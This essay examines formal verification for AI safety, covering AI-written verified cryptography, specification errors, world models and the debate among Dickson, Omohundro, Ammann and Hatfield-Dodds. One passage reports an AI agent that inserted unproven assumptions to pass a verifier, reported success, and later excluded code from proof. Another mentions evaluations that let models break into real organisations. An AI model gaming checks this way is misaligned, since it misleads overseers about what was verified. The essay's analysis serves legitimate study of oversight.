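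The collection has about 78,000 lines of code, including ciphers, internet protocols and a messaging client. The agents wrote all but one module, and GNATprove proved 49,280 proof obligations. For FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme designed to resist quantum computers, the agents needed about six hours of supervision. A junior developer had spent about six weeks on a comparable version, though Philipp says this single comparison is only illustrative.

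The proofs for the hash functions, the AES cipher and one key-exchange function show that the code computes the right result. Those for the post-quantum schemes and most of the protocol code show only that the program has no run-time errors, such as reading beyond the end of a list. Two defects survived in code with this weaker kind of proof.

One error was in FrodoKEM's encoder, which spreads a secret message over 64 numbers. The scheme comes in three sizes, which store two, three or four bits in each number. The agent's encoder always stored two, so it passed the official tests for the smallest size and failed them for the larger ones. The specification didn't require the number of bits to match the chosen size. Philipp calls this a correct proof of a wrong specification, but according to his own table, the agents had proved nothing about what the encoder computes.

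The other defect was in SSH, a protocol for secure remote login. Each side computes its keys by joining four items in a fixed order and hashing the result. The specification omitted the order that the standard prescribes, and the agent swapped the second and third items. When the program connected to OpenSSH, an independent implementation, the opening handshake succeeded because it does not use these keys, but the first encrypted packet failed. Testing two copies of the agent's program against each other would not have revealed the mistake, because both would have used the same wrong order.

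An agent also bypassed the verifier in an early version of another scheme, ML-KEM. When it could not prove some obligations, it inserted statements that make GNATprove accept a fact without proof, and then reported success. A human reviewer noticed, and the agents' instructions now forbid this. Agents then began to mark many pieces of code as outside the proof. The missing requirement here was that the proof itself cover all the code and add no assumptions. A check like Lean's axiom audit could enforce the ban on assumptions, but a person must judge each exclusion because some code, such as the code that handles network connections, has to stay outside the proof.

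Philipp suggests that standards bodies publish machine-readable specifications along with their documents. With those specifications, the verifier would have rejected both the encoder and the SSH keys.

Users of verified software also need to know what the proofs cover. In *Verification Facade*, Kobeissi (2026) uses the title phrase for verification that covers less than it appears to. *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (Symbolic Software, 2026) recounts that his company reported five vulnerabilities in CE Labs' cryptographic libraries in February 2026. CE Labs replied that nobody had found a bug in the verified code. A customer who knows only that a library is "formally verified" cannot judge such a dispute.

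### Perception and the whole system

The SSH standard fixes the order of the items, so someone can write that order as a formula, but no standard defines a pedestrian in pixels. A pedestrian may be wearing a raincoat or standing behind a parked car with only their head showing, and a picture of a person on the side of a bus is not a pedestrian. Developers instead use labelled photographs, which specify the right answer only for those photographs. A hand-written recognition program would have the same problem as a neural network.

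In 2022, Sanjit Seshia, Dorsa Sadigh and Shankar Sastry proposed that engineers verifying AI start by specifying the behaviour of the whole system. For a car that uses a vision network, they would first specify what the car must do, such as keep its distance from every object, and then derive the requirements for the network.

For the braking car, the specification is d ≥ 0. Suppose the car drives at a constant 20 m/s and is 45 metres from a stationary obstacle when the camera takes the first image that shows it. The car needs 25 metres to stop, so it must start braking within 20 metres, or one second. Suppose also that the camera takes ten images per second, and that the brakes act within a tenth of a second and then stay on. To meet the specification, the network has to report the obstacle in at least one of the first ten images.

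This is much easier than recognising every pedestrian. The network may miss the obstacle nine times in a row, or misclassify a pedestrian as a lamp post, as long as the car brakes for both. Engineers can also use the derivation to work out where to look for failures. They can ignore a miss at 200 metres, but not ten misses in a row at 45 metres.

The new requirement is precise, but it still refers to an obstacle in the world. Developers can test it in a simulator or on a test track, where they know the position of every object. To prove from the pixels alone that it holds for all images, they would need a definition of the images that show an obstacle, which they still lack.

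An obstacle's category matters again once obstacles can move. Under the earlier assumptions about the car's brakes and reaction time, the minimum distance at which the car may still accelerate rises from 27.5 metres for a stationary obstacle to 43.3 metres for a cyclist approaching at 6 m/s and 64.3 metres for an oncoming car at 14 m/s. If the system can't tell a bollard from an oncoming car, it has to keep 64 metres from both, which would make driving in a town almost impossible.

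The car also must not brake without a reason, since the driver behind may not react in time. So it has to distinguish a rock from a plastic bag, and laser scanners do not solve this because they detect a surface on both. Some requirements also conflict. For example, a car may have to cross a solid line to avoid hitting someone. Engineers can rank the rules to handle such conflicts, but people have to choose the ranking.

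### Harm, consent and honesty

Engineers writing a specification for the braking car could start by measuring a distance. Harm, consent and honesty have no such measurement, and there is a strong case that no formula can define them completely.

The definition of harm that Dalrymple and colleagues suggested depends on a stated default. Suppose a surgeon saves a dying patient but leaves her with a limp that the standard operation would have avoided. The surgeon has harmed her if the default is the standard operation, but not if it is no treatment. A computer can apply the definition with either default, but someone has to choose the default first, and that is a moral choice.

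A developer might require an AI agent to share medical records only if the database contains the entry "consent = yes". The agent can satisfy this requirement by hiding the question in a page of settings that most people accept unread. Consent requires that the patient understood the question and was free to refuse, and the entry does not establish either.

Honesty requires more than making true statements. If a buyer asks whether a used car has been in an accident, an AI working for the seller could answer that the previous owner never reported one. This may be true even if the AI has a record of a crash. A stricter rule would forbid answers that give the buyer a false belief, but the verifier would need a model of what the buyer will conclude to check it.

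The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made a more general point in 1958, using the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but someone has to decide whether it covers roller skates or a toy car, and no wording settles every case in advance. This is a better reason than Young's argument from information theory to expect any definition of harm to be incomplete.

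Supporters of formal guarantees can reply that preventing a particular catastrophe doesn't require a complete definition of harm. A specification can require a DNA-making machine to reject every order that matches a list of dangerous sequences, or a power grid controller to keep the frequency between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz. A computer can check these requirements because they concern strings of letters and measured quantities.

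The reply is most convincing when a disaster must involve something measurable. If a grid collapses, its frequency or voltage leaves the permitted range, whether the cause was a storm, a hacker or a faulty AI. A requirement on these quantities covers causes that nobody foresaw. The DNA list is weaker, because it covers only known sequences and a buyer might order a dangerous one in pieces from several suppliers. It is hard to think of a comparable quantity to limit if an AI gradually persuades voters of falsehoods.

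Partial specifications can also have useless solutions, like the empty list. A grid controller could hold the frequency steady by disconnecting every customer, so engineers must also require it to deliver power. With such additions, partial specifications can protect well against a few physical disasters, but they offer little protection against bad advice.

### How engineers test specifications

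A proof can succeed even when its specification is too weak, so engineers test specifications separately. One method is to restore a known bug and check whether the verifier rejects the program. DeepMind's researchers, who spent more effort on specifications than on proofs, did this with two old bugs in Signal's code. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) did it for 500 reported problems in real Python projects, where the repaired code had to satisfy each specification and the faulty code had to violate it.

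In one of these problems, a plotting library cut off part of a histogram because it had calculated the plot's limits from too few points. The new specification requires that every point lie within the limits and that each of the four sides touch a point. Without the second condition, a program could return enormous limits and still satisfy the specification. Restoring the old bug would not reveal that this condition was missing, because the bug already violates the first one.

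*Mutation testing* can expose such gaps by introducing many small faults into a program and checking whether it still satisfies its specification. Suppose the specification for the earlier program that finds the largest number in a list requires only that the result m be at least as large as every number. Changing `m = a[i]` to `m = a[i] + 1` makes the program wrong, but it still satisfies the specification, which should also have required that m be in the list. A person has to examine each change that passes, because some do not point to a gap. Replacing `>` with `>=` in the same program, for example, does not affect the result.

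In *MutDafny*, Amaral and Mendes (2025) applied mutation testing to 794 Dafny programs, using 40 kinds of change. Among the undetected changes they examined by hand, they found five weak specifications, an average of one per 241 lines of code. Mutation testing therefore finds real weaknesses, but these figures do not show how many it misses. *SpecRL* (2026) instead has a language model propose plausible wrong outputs, such as 8 for the largest number in the list (3, 7), and scores a specification by the share of them it rejects. In interviews cited by *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026), 7 of 30 practitioners said they used mutation testing to check whether a property was real, and 8 said they inspected examples.

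A requirement can also be true for a trivial reason. "Whenever the sensors report an obstacle, the car brakes" holds in any model where the sensors never report anything. A *vacuity check* changes part of the requirement, for instance by replacing "the car brakes" with something impossible, and tests whether the requirement still holds. If it does, the original proof provided no evidence about braking. In 1997 Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM reported that about 20 per cent of formulas were trivially true in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. In their experience, a trivially true formula always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the surroundings.

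Engineers can also check a specification by trying to prove a property that should follow from it. For FrodoKEM, decoding an encoded message should return the original. The agent's encoder would have failed this test for the larger sizes, which need 192 or 256 bits, because 64 numbers with two bits each hold only 128. But the SSH error would have passed a similar test that both sides derive the same keys, because the keys still match if both sides make the same mistake.

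Human review can catch a missing requirement that none of these tests covers, but people also make many mistakes when they write specifications. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) had AI agents audit CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 short programming tasks with human-written specifications in Lean. The audit found arguable errors in 80 of them, and the benchmark's authors accepted every finding. Earlier tests with automatically generated inputs had flagged only 18. A team verifying an encryption protocol has more reason to be careful than people compiling exercises, so its error rate may be lower, but AI reviewers still seem well worth adding to human ones.

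### How well language models write specifications

If people make so many errors, developers might ask a language model to translate their requirements. The translation is often into linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. A small error can change the meaning. For example, the reasonable-sounding requirement "It is always true that if an obstacle appears, the car eventually brakes" allows the car to brake after the collision.

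*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) reports that models reached or approached perfect scores on 11 of 15 requirements after seeing a few examples, but 15 is a small sample. The paper recommends that people check complex requirements of the form "if this, then that". Many safety requirements have that form.

Sosso and colleagues report that the best system on the CLEVER tasks, which used Claude Opus 4.6, wrote valid specifications for 98.8 per cent of them, but AI agents judged what was valid. A stricter test is to prove that the model's specification is equivalent to the human one. On the 80 tasks whose human specification was sound, the same system passed this test for 65, after several attempts with different instructions. Most of its other specifications for these tasks reflected different but defensible readings of the task. The equivalence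 test can still pass bad specifications, because any two specifications that no program can satisfy are logically equivalent, even if they have little else in common.

The results are much worse for real software. Ma and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 to write specifications for their 500 problems, and only 56 per cent passed an audit. In 42.5 per cent of cases, the specification left out something that the repair had to change, and in 13.1 per cent it ruled out correct behaviour. The auditors were also language models, so these figures are estimates.

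Ma and colleagues then measured how much a good specification helps. Without any specification, the model's repairs passed the projects' tests in 85 per cent of cases. The pass rate did not improve when the model wrote its own specification and verified its repair against it, but it rose to about 95 per cent when the model received a correct one. Part of the gain came from learning which functions to change, but the pass rate was 6.9 percentage points higher with the specification than with that information alone. However, the system that produced the correct specifications had seen the finished repairs, which do not exist when a developer is fixing a new bug.

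Lahiri (2026) points out in *Intent Formalization* that only the user can ultimately judge whether a specification is right. He proposes that tools check specifications through brief exchanges with the user and through tests. For the list of patients, such a tool could show the receptionist two people called Smith and ask which should come first. She could answer without reading a formula. But a person or program first has to come up with this case, and omissions were the most common error in the specifications for real software.

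## Can a model of an open environment be accurate enough?

Even with the right specification, a proof about the physical world needs a model of what the system's actions will cause. The earlier proof assumed that braking would slow the car at 8 m/s², and showed that the car could stop from 20 m/s within 25 metres. If rain halves the friction between the tyres and the road, the car slows at only 4 m/s² and needs 50 metres to stop. If the driver brakes 25 metres from an obstacle, the car hits it at about 14 m/s (51 km/h).

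No step of the proof was wrong. The margin m = d − v²/(2b) stays constant as long as the car slows at the assumed rate b. If it really slows at the rate a, the margin changes at the rate

m′ = −v + v × a/b

This is zero when a equals b, but −v/2 when a is half of b. For a car that starts braking with a margin of zero, the calculated margin falls to −9 metres within a second. More generally, Mitsch and Platzer write in *ModelPlex* that every model deviates from the real world, and that if the real system does not fit the model, "all bets are off".

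Engineers know that friction matters and can measure it, but a public road, a hospital or the internet also contains influences that nobody has thought of. Researchers disagree about how much a proof is worth in such environments.

### Failures around verified programs

False assumptions cause trouble even in ordinary software. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three verified systems. Each system keeps copies of data on several computers in agreement. They found 16 bugs:

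| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code between the verified program and the network, disk and memory | 11 | One system assumed that the network never loses a message, so a single lost message could hide an update for good |
| Specifications | 2 | A check tested the wrong variable and could never fail |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool reported success after the prover had crashed |

Eleven of the 16 bugs came from wrong assumptions about the program's immediate surroundings. Five involved communication, three involved the disk, and three involved limits on memory or message size. For example, one system deleted its old backup before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash at that moment lost the data.

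Fonseca and colleagues searched specifically for bugs in the verified protocols, the rules by which the computers reach agreement, and found none. In a year's bug reports for four unverified systems, they counted 12 bugs in the corresponding parts. The three verified systems were research prototypes, so the numbers may not carry over to other software, but the proofs seem to have worked for the parts they covered.

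The assumptions that failed were also easy to locate. Most were in a few hundred lines of code at the edge of the verified program, and the test kit that Fonseca and colleagues built for this code detects 13 of the 16 bugs. In an open environment, engineers have no single place to find and test all the assumptions. Even the assumption that a system is isolated can be false. In 2026, misconfigured evaluations let Anthropic's models break into three real organisations.

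### Missing rules and missing measurements

In August 2024, three months after Dalrymple and colleagues proposed guaranteed safe AI, Andrew Dickson argued in an essay that strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats were not in sight. He also criticised Tegmark and Omohundro's *Provably safe systems* (2023), which presents proof as the only way to guarantee control of a generally intelligent AI.

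Dickson first claims that proofs apply to symbols, not to the world. Engineers formally checked the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but they did not prove that the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about a fifth of the failure risk to software. On these figures, perfect software would have saved about 10 of every 100 missions, and about 40 would still have failed.

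He then argues that biology and society have no complete set of rules to put into a model. He thinks that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating the virus and a human body over several years. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Misinformation seems even harder to him, because a chatbot's developer does not know who will read an answer or what they will do with it. A genuine photograph can also mislead people when someone shows it out of context.

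Even with complete rules, a simulation needs a starting state. In 2024 scientists at Google finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain. The map took up 1.4 petabytes, and people still had to correct it by hand.

Omohundro replied that the rules are already known, citing the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues that the known laws of physics cover everything in ordinary human experience. Experiments have tested these laws at energies up to about 10¹¹ electronvolts, while a chemical bond involves less than 10 electronvolts. Engineers have developed simpler models of fluids, metals and circuits from theory or measurement, and some researchers have begun to write such models in Lean.

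This answers the claim that nobody knows the rules, but a doctor cannot use the laws of particle physics to predict whether a patient will recover. Other participants in the discussion pointed out that nobody can calculate most everyday events from these laws, and that engineers instead rely on measurements of larger things.

Omohundro's better argument is that a proof does not have to predict every detail. A weight on a spring obeys the equation m × x″ = −k × x, where x is its distance from the centre, m its mass and k the stiffness of the spring. Its total energy

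E = m × v²/2 + k × x²/2

never changes. Neither term can be negative, so the weight never gets further from the centre than √(2E/k). If someone pulls it out to somewhere between 9 and 11 centimetres and lets go, it stays within 11 centimetres forever. Nobody needs to know exactly where it started, and the bound has no time limit.

For systems with such an invariant, this answers Dickson's claims about starting states and about guarantees that hold only briefly. But the equation leaves out the energy a person adds by pushing the weight, and nobody knows a useful invariant for a patient's illness or an election campaign.

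### Models that are cautious instead of exact

Nora Ammann generalises this idea in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). The model may leave a quantity unspecified as long as everything in the model is true. For example, it can include an upper bound of 50 degrees on a temperature without predicting the exact temperature.

Such a model *over-approximates* the world. It allows everything that can happen, and usually some things that cannot. If nothing the model allows leads to harm, nothing that really happens will either. Engineers do not need complete data about the starting state, because the model can include every state that fits the measurements.

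A model can also leave out small details. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation, and the hardest part to simulate was the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat. Adding three springs to the simulation imitated the rubber well enough for the robot to beat most people. But Ammann acknowledges that nobody has proved a limit on the error of this approximation. The robot's success is therefore evidence that simple models can be useful, but not that they are sound.

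### Two ways to control DNA synthesis

The two sides understand the task differently, as in the case of a machine that makes DNA to order. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds interpreted Tegmark and Omohundro as asking for a proof that each DNA sequence is safe for humans, which he thought would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Hatfield-Dodds does not oppose formal methods in general, and he maintains a widely used tool that tests programs against stated properties.

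Omohundro answered that he and Tegmark had not proposed such a proof. Under their proposal, a biosafety board would decide which sequences are safe and sign them cryptographically, and the machine would make only signed sequences. The theorem would be about the machine, which is far easier to model than a human body. The board's members would still have to judge the biology, and researchers with a new sequence would have to wait for a decision.

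Ammann would have a computer assess the biology, but would ask a narrower question than Dickson's. To infect someone, a virus has to get into a human cell. The computer would pair every protein of the virus with every protein on the surface of human cells and model whether the two could let the virus in. If no pair could, the virus passes the check. The check over-approximates the set of harmful viruses, because many viruses that can enter a cell do little harm.

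The number of pairs is manageable. If a virus has 10 proteins and human cells have 3,000 on their surfaces, the computer has to check 30,000 pairs. But each check must give a reliable bound rather than a best guess. If each check has a one in a million chance of missing a way into the cell, the chance of missing at least one could be as high as 3 per cent. Some viruses, including herpes viruses, need several proteins working together to enter a cell, so checking single pairs could miss them. Ammann concedes that the method would also reject some useful gene therapies, because they have to enter cells too.

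Neither scheme exists yet, but both show that Dickson's full simulation of a body is not the only option. They do not refute his broader doubt about biology, because Omohundro avoids the question of what a sequence does in the body, and Ammann's method covers only harm that begins when a virus enters a cell.

### Protecting the target instead of modelling the attacker

One participant in the discussion asked how anyone could prove that an AI's program will not damage another computer. A series of requests that each look harmless might trigger an unknown bug in an old database server on the internet. The verifier would need an exact model of that server and every other machine the program could reach.

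Omohundro would instead prove that the server is secure. The model can then allow any sequence of messages, so nobody has to predict what an attacker will send. This over-approximation does little harm, because a server can refuse malformed requests. This example is the strongest case for his view that people should design systems for proof instead of trying to verify whatever exists. But existing servers, including the old database, remain vulnerable until someone rebuilds them.

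Goldhaber and Omohundro, in *Provably Safe AI*, want to extend this to hardware that can enforce agreements between several parties. But hardware has physical surroundings too. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads certain memory cells repeatedly until the contents of neighbouring cells change. A proof that treats memory as perfect storage does not rule this out. Omohundro himself uses this example to argue that the model should include the chip's electrical behaviour.

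Omohundro points out that engineers already build bridges that stand for centuries, using rules based on physics and experiment. A computer could check that a design follows those rules. Critics reply that the rules work because designers want their bridges to stand. An AI trying to make a bridge collapse could look for a design that follows every rule and still fails. Omohundro agrees that current engineering practice would not withstand such an adversary, and he wants proofs that cover every attack in a stated class. Someone would still have to choose the class, and an attack outside it could succeed.

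### Probabilities and attackers

In 2024 a container ship lost power and destroyed the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, killing six people. A participant in the discussion asked how anyone could have proved that the ship would keep its power. Nobody can model a whole ship at the level of basic physics, and on a circuit diagram the power source never fails. Omohundro answered that people cannot prevent all physical failures, but they can bound the probability of failure and limit the damage.

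Dickson thinks guarantees of this kind are much less useful than advocates suggest, because few people would want a DNA machine that makes a dangerous pathogen even 1 per cent of the time. Ammann calls this a false choice between certainty and mere estimates, because one can also prove an upper limit on a probability. Her example is a guarantee that a component has at most a 1 per cent chance of exceeding 15 °C.

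Ammann is right that such a limit is more than an estimate, and it suits failures caused by weather or wear. It is less useful against people who try to cause the failure, because small risks add up over repeated attempts and an attacker who finds an input that works can use it every time. Dickson's objection therefore still applies to misuse and hostile AI unless the limit is extremely low or holds for the worst input an attacker could choose.

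### Moving the problem into the world model

Hatfield-Dodds objects to the framework itself. If a developer proves that an AI is safe relative to a world model, someone still has to show that the model matches the world, so the developer has only moved the problem. He would rather people list the specific dangers that worry them and examine each one directly.

Ammann replies that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a written model lets other people inspect them. Developers could also use the same model for many AI systems. Experts who have checked a model of a power grid, for instance, would not need to check it again each time a company offered a new AI to run the grid. Moving the problem from the AI to the model is therefore worthwhile if the model is easier to examine. A model of a grid probably is, but nobody has shown this for a model of a conversation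 with a patient.

The machine-learning researcher Tom Dietterich similarly objects that proving safety in an open world would require perfect knowledge of one's own uncertainty, which is impossible. Ammann answers that people can specify conservative limits for a particular setting without completely defining safety. That makes the specification easier but does not answer Dietterich, because an influence missing from the model can still push the system past those limits.

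In a comment on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds complained that advocates talk about well-understood domains when they discuss whether the approach is feasible, but about powerful AI in general when they explain why it matters. The complaint seems fair for some of the advocates' writing, but Ammann is careful about the scope of her claims. She does not claim that the approach can make chatbots safe, and she excludes any AI that could discover and exploit new laws of physics.

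Dickson expected AI to help with proofs, but to help with models and specifications only when it was too late. Ammann expected AI assistants to suggest parts of a model, find contradictions and show people surprising consequences. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, reported that the success rate of automatic verification had risen from 68 to 96 per cent in a year, and AI has since written far larger proofs. But Dickson had already conceded that proofs would improve, and there is no comparable evidence about models of open environments. ARIA has meanwhile moved its programme towards cybersecurity.

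Dickson also asked how a buyer could know that a machine matches the one described in the proof, since its circuits might contain a defect or a hidden back door. Ammann would attach a cryptographic certificate to the proof and run the system on tamper-resistant hardware. This can show that nobody has replaced the software, but the buyer must still trust whoever made and inspected the hardware.

### What caution costs

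An engineer who knows that roads get wet could assume braking of 4 m/s² at all times. With the earlier reaction time of 0.1 seconds, a car at 20 m/s may then accelerate only if it has 53 metres of clear road, instead of 27.5. If the driver can see only 27.5 metres ahead, the top speed falls from 20 to about 14 m/s. If the engineer allows for ice by assuming braking of 2 m/s², the top speed falls to 10 m/s (36 km/h), even on a dry summer day.

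No friction value above zero is safe to assume for every road, because a car on wet ice may hardly slow at all. An engineer has to exclude some roads, measure the friction, or accept a small probability of failure.

Caution about people restricts the car even more. Suppose a pedestrian stands one metre from the car's path and could step into it at 2 m/s, which takes half a second. If the car needs 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes at 8 m/s², it can stop in that time only if it was travelling at 3.2 m/s or less. A car that allowed for this would pass every pedestrian at the kerb at under 12 km/h. Human drivers go faster because they assume, nearly always correctly, that most people will not step out.

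Hatfield-Dodds finds it hard to believe that anyone can build over-approximations that are both sound and useful. The braking theorem shows that it is possible for a car and an obstacle, but the pedestrian example shows that an over-approximation can easily stop being useful.

*Short horizons* reduce the need for caution. Suppose a forecast of 2,000 megawatts of electricity demand may be wrong by up to 5 per cent a day ahead, but only 1 per cent an hour ahead. A plan for the whole day then needs 100 megawatts in reserve, and a plan for the next hour needs 20. But planning hourly requires power stations that can start within an hour, and the verifier has to approve 24 plans a day.

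Dickson objects that guarantees over short periods are of little use. Ammann replies that in a version of the Simplex architecture, the verifier may only need to look two steps ahead and check that the backup controller could still take over. Repeating the check can protect the system indefinitely. This is a good answer for a car, which can stop, but not for a drug whose side effects appear after ten years, because no backup can undo the treatment.

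*Monitoring* tests the model's assumptions during operation. ModelPlex generates a program that compares the measured motion with what the model allows and triggers a safe response if the two do not match. *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic* points out that the checks are formulas about real numbers, which a computer cannot run directly. Translating them into a working program therefore also requires proof.

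A monitor can also detect the problem too late. Suppose the car on the wet road starts braking with 25 metres left, and its speed readings may be wrong by ±0.5 m/s. After a quarter of a second, the model predicts a speed of 18 m/s and the real speed is 19. Until then, the difference is small enough to be a measurement error. The car now has 20 metres left but needs 45 to stop, and the safe response is to brake, which relies on the missing friction. Gentle braking at 2 m/s² beforehand would not have revealed the problem, because the wet road has enough friction for 4 m/s².

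A monitor is still useful when the guarantee is real, because the guarantee is conditional and the monitor checks the condition. Hatfield-Dodds considers monitors an excellent idea but thinks a real guarantee would make them pointless. That is wrong for a conditional guarantee, though his remark does apply to advocates who present such a proof as unconditional.

### From compilers to persuasion

How cautious a model has to be depends on what it must describe:

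| Domain | What the model must describe | A cautious assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler | Two languages and a processor | The input may be any valid program | The processor differs from its description |
| Rail signalling | Track, signals, and the position and brakes of each train | Every train brakes as badly as the rules permit | Leaves or rust hide a train from the detectors |
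| Power grid | Electrical equations, demand, weather and breakdowns | Demand is at its peak and several stations fail | A storm disables more stations than assumed |
| Public road | Road users, objects, weather and sensors | People may move in any direction up to a stated speed | Traffic becomes too slow to be useful |
| Biology | Molecules, cells and bodies, over years | Anything that can enter a human cell is dangerous | Harm comes by another route |
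| Human persuasion | What people believe and how they react | The AI may send only a few bits of information | A short message does the harm |

Rail signalling is easier than driving partly because people changed the surroundings to suit the model. They put trains on fixed tracks, fenced the tracks off and gave every driver the same rules. Separate lanes could do the same for driverless cars, but those cars could no longer go everywhere.

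A power grid depends on human behaviour, but mostly on averages. Suppose a million households each have an independent 1 per cent chance of running a 2-kilowatt kettle at a given moment. Together the kettles use about 20 megawatts, and the total almost never varies from this by more than 1 megawatt. Ammann relies on such averages when she lists grids, along with supply chains, among the suitable domains. The averages become unreliable when people act together. If 300,000 households put the kettle on at half-time in a televised football final, their kettles use 600 megawatts. Grid operators can plan for this surge only if they know that the match affects demand.

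Persuasion has no such average, because the harm may depend on one person's reaction to one message. Another commenter asked Ammann for an over-approximation of human psychology. Her essay offers at most a partial answer, which is to limit how much the AI can communicate. The AI has to prove that its solution is correct and that no other solution exists. Its only choice is then whether to give that solution or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information, too little to hide a message in.

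Few useful tasks have only one correct answer. If a timetable has a million acceptable versions, the AI's choice among them can convey about 20 bits. A 100-word reply with two acceptable choices for each word can convey 100 bits. Nobody knows how many bits are safe, and the time the AI takes to respond could also carry information. Dickson's claim about misinformation therefore remains unanswered, and Ammann does not expect to answer it for chatbots.

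### Results that could settle the dispute

Much of the disagreement is about testable facts. Hatfield-Dodds has offered to bet that someone will pick a mechanical lock that has been formally verified against picking. A lock is small enough to model in detail, so failure would cast doubt on larger projects, although success would show little about hospitals. A reader asked whether a custom-made device that defeats the lock in some surprising way would count. The lock's designer would need to have modelled that device too.

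To test Ammann's method in biology, a laboratory could give it a large set of well-studied viruses without revealing which ones infect people. If the method passed even one virus that enters human cells, it would be unsound. The share of harmless viruses and useful therapies it rejected would measure how overly strict it is.

A power grid operator could run the AI with its verifier for several years and publish every time something happened that the model did not allow for, along with the money spent on extra reserves. The operator could run the same grid on ordinary engineering rules in alternate weeks to show whether the proofs made any difference.

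Such a trial could quickly reveal a bad model, but it could not confirm a very good one. In the earlier grid example, the chance of an error in the model had to stay below about 4 in a million per hour. By the 3/n rule, supporting that figure with 95 per cent confidence would take 750,000 hours without an error, or about 86 years on one grid. A hundred similar grids could provide the data in less than a year, but only if their errors were independent. They may not be, because a heatwave or a shared software fault can affect many grids at once.
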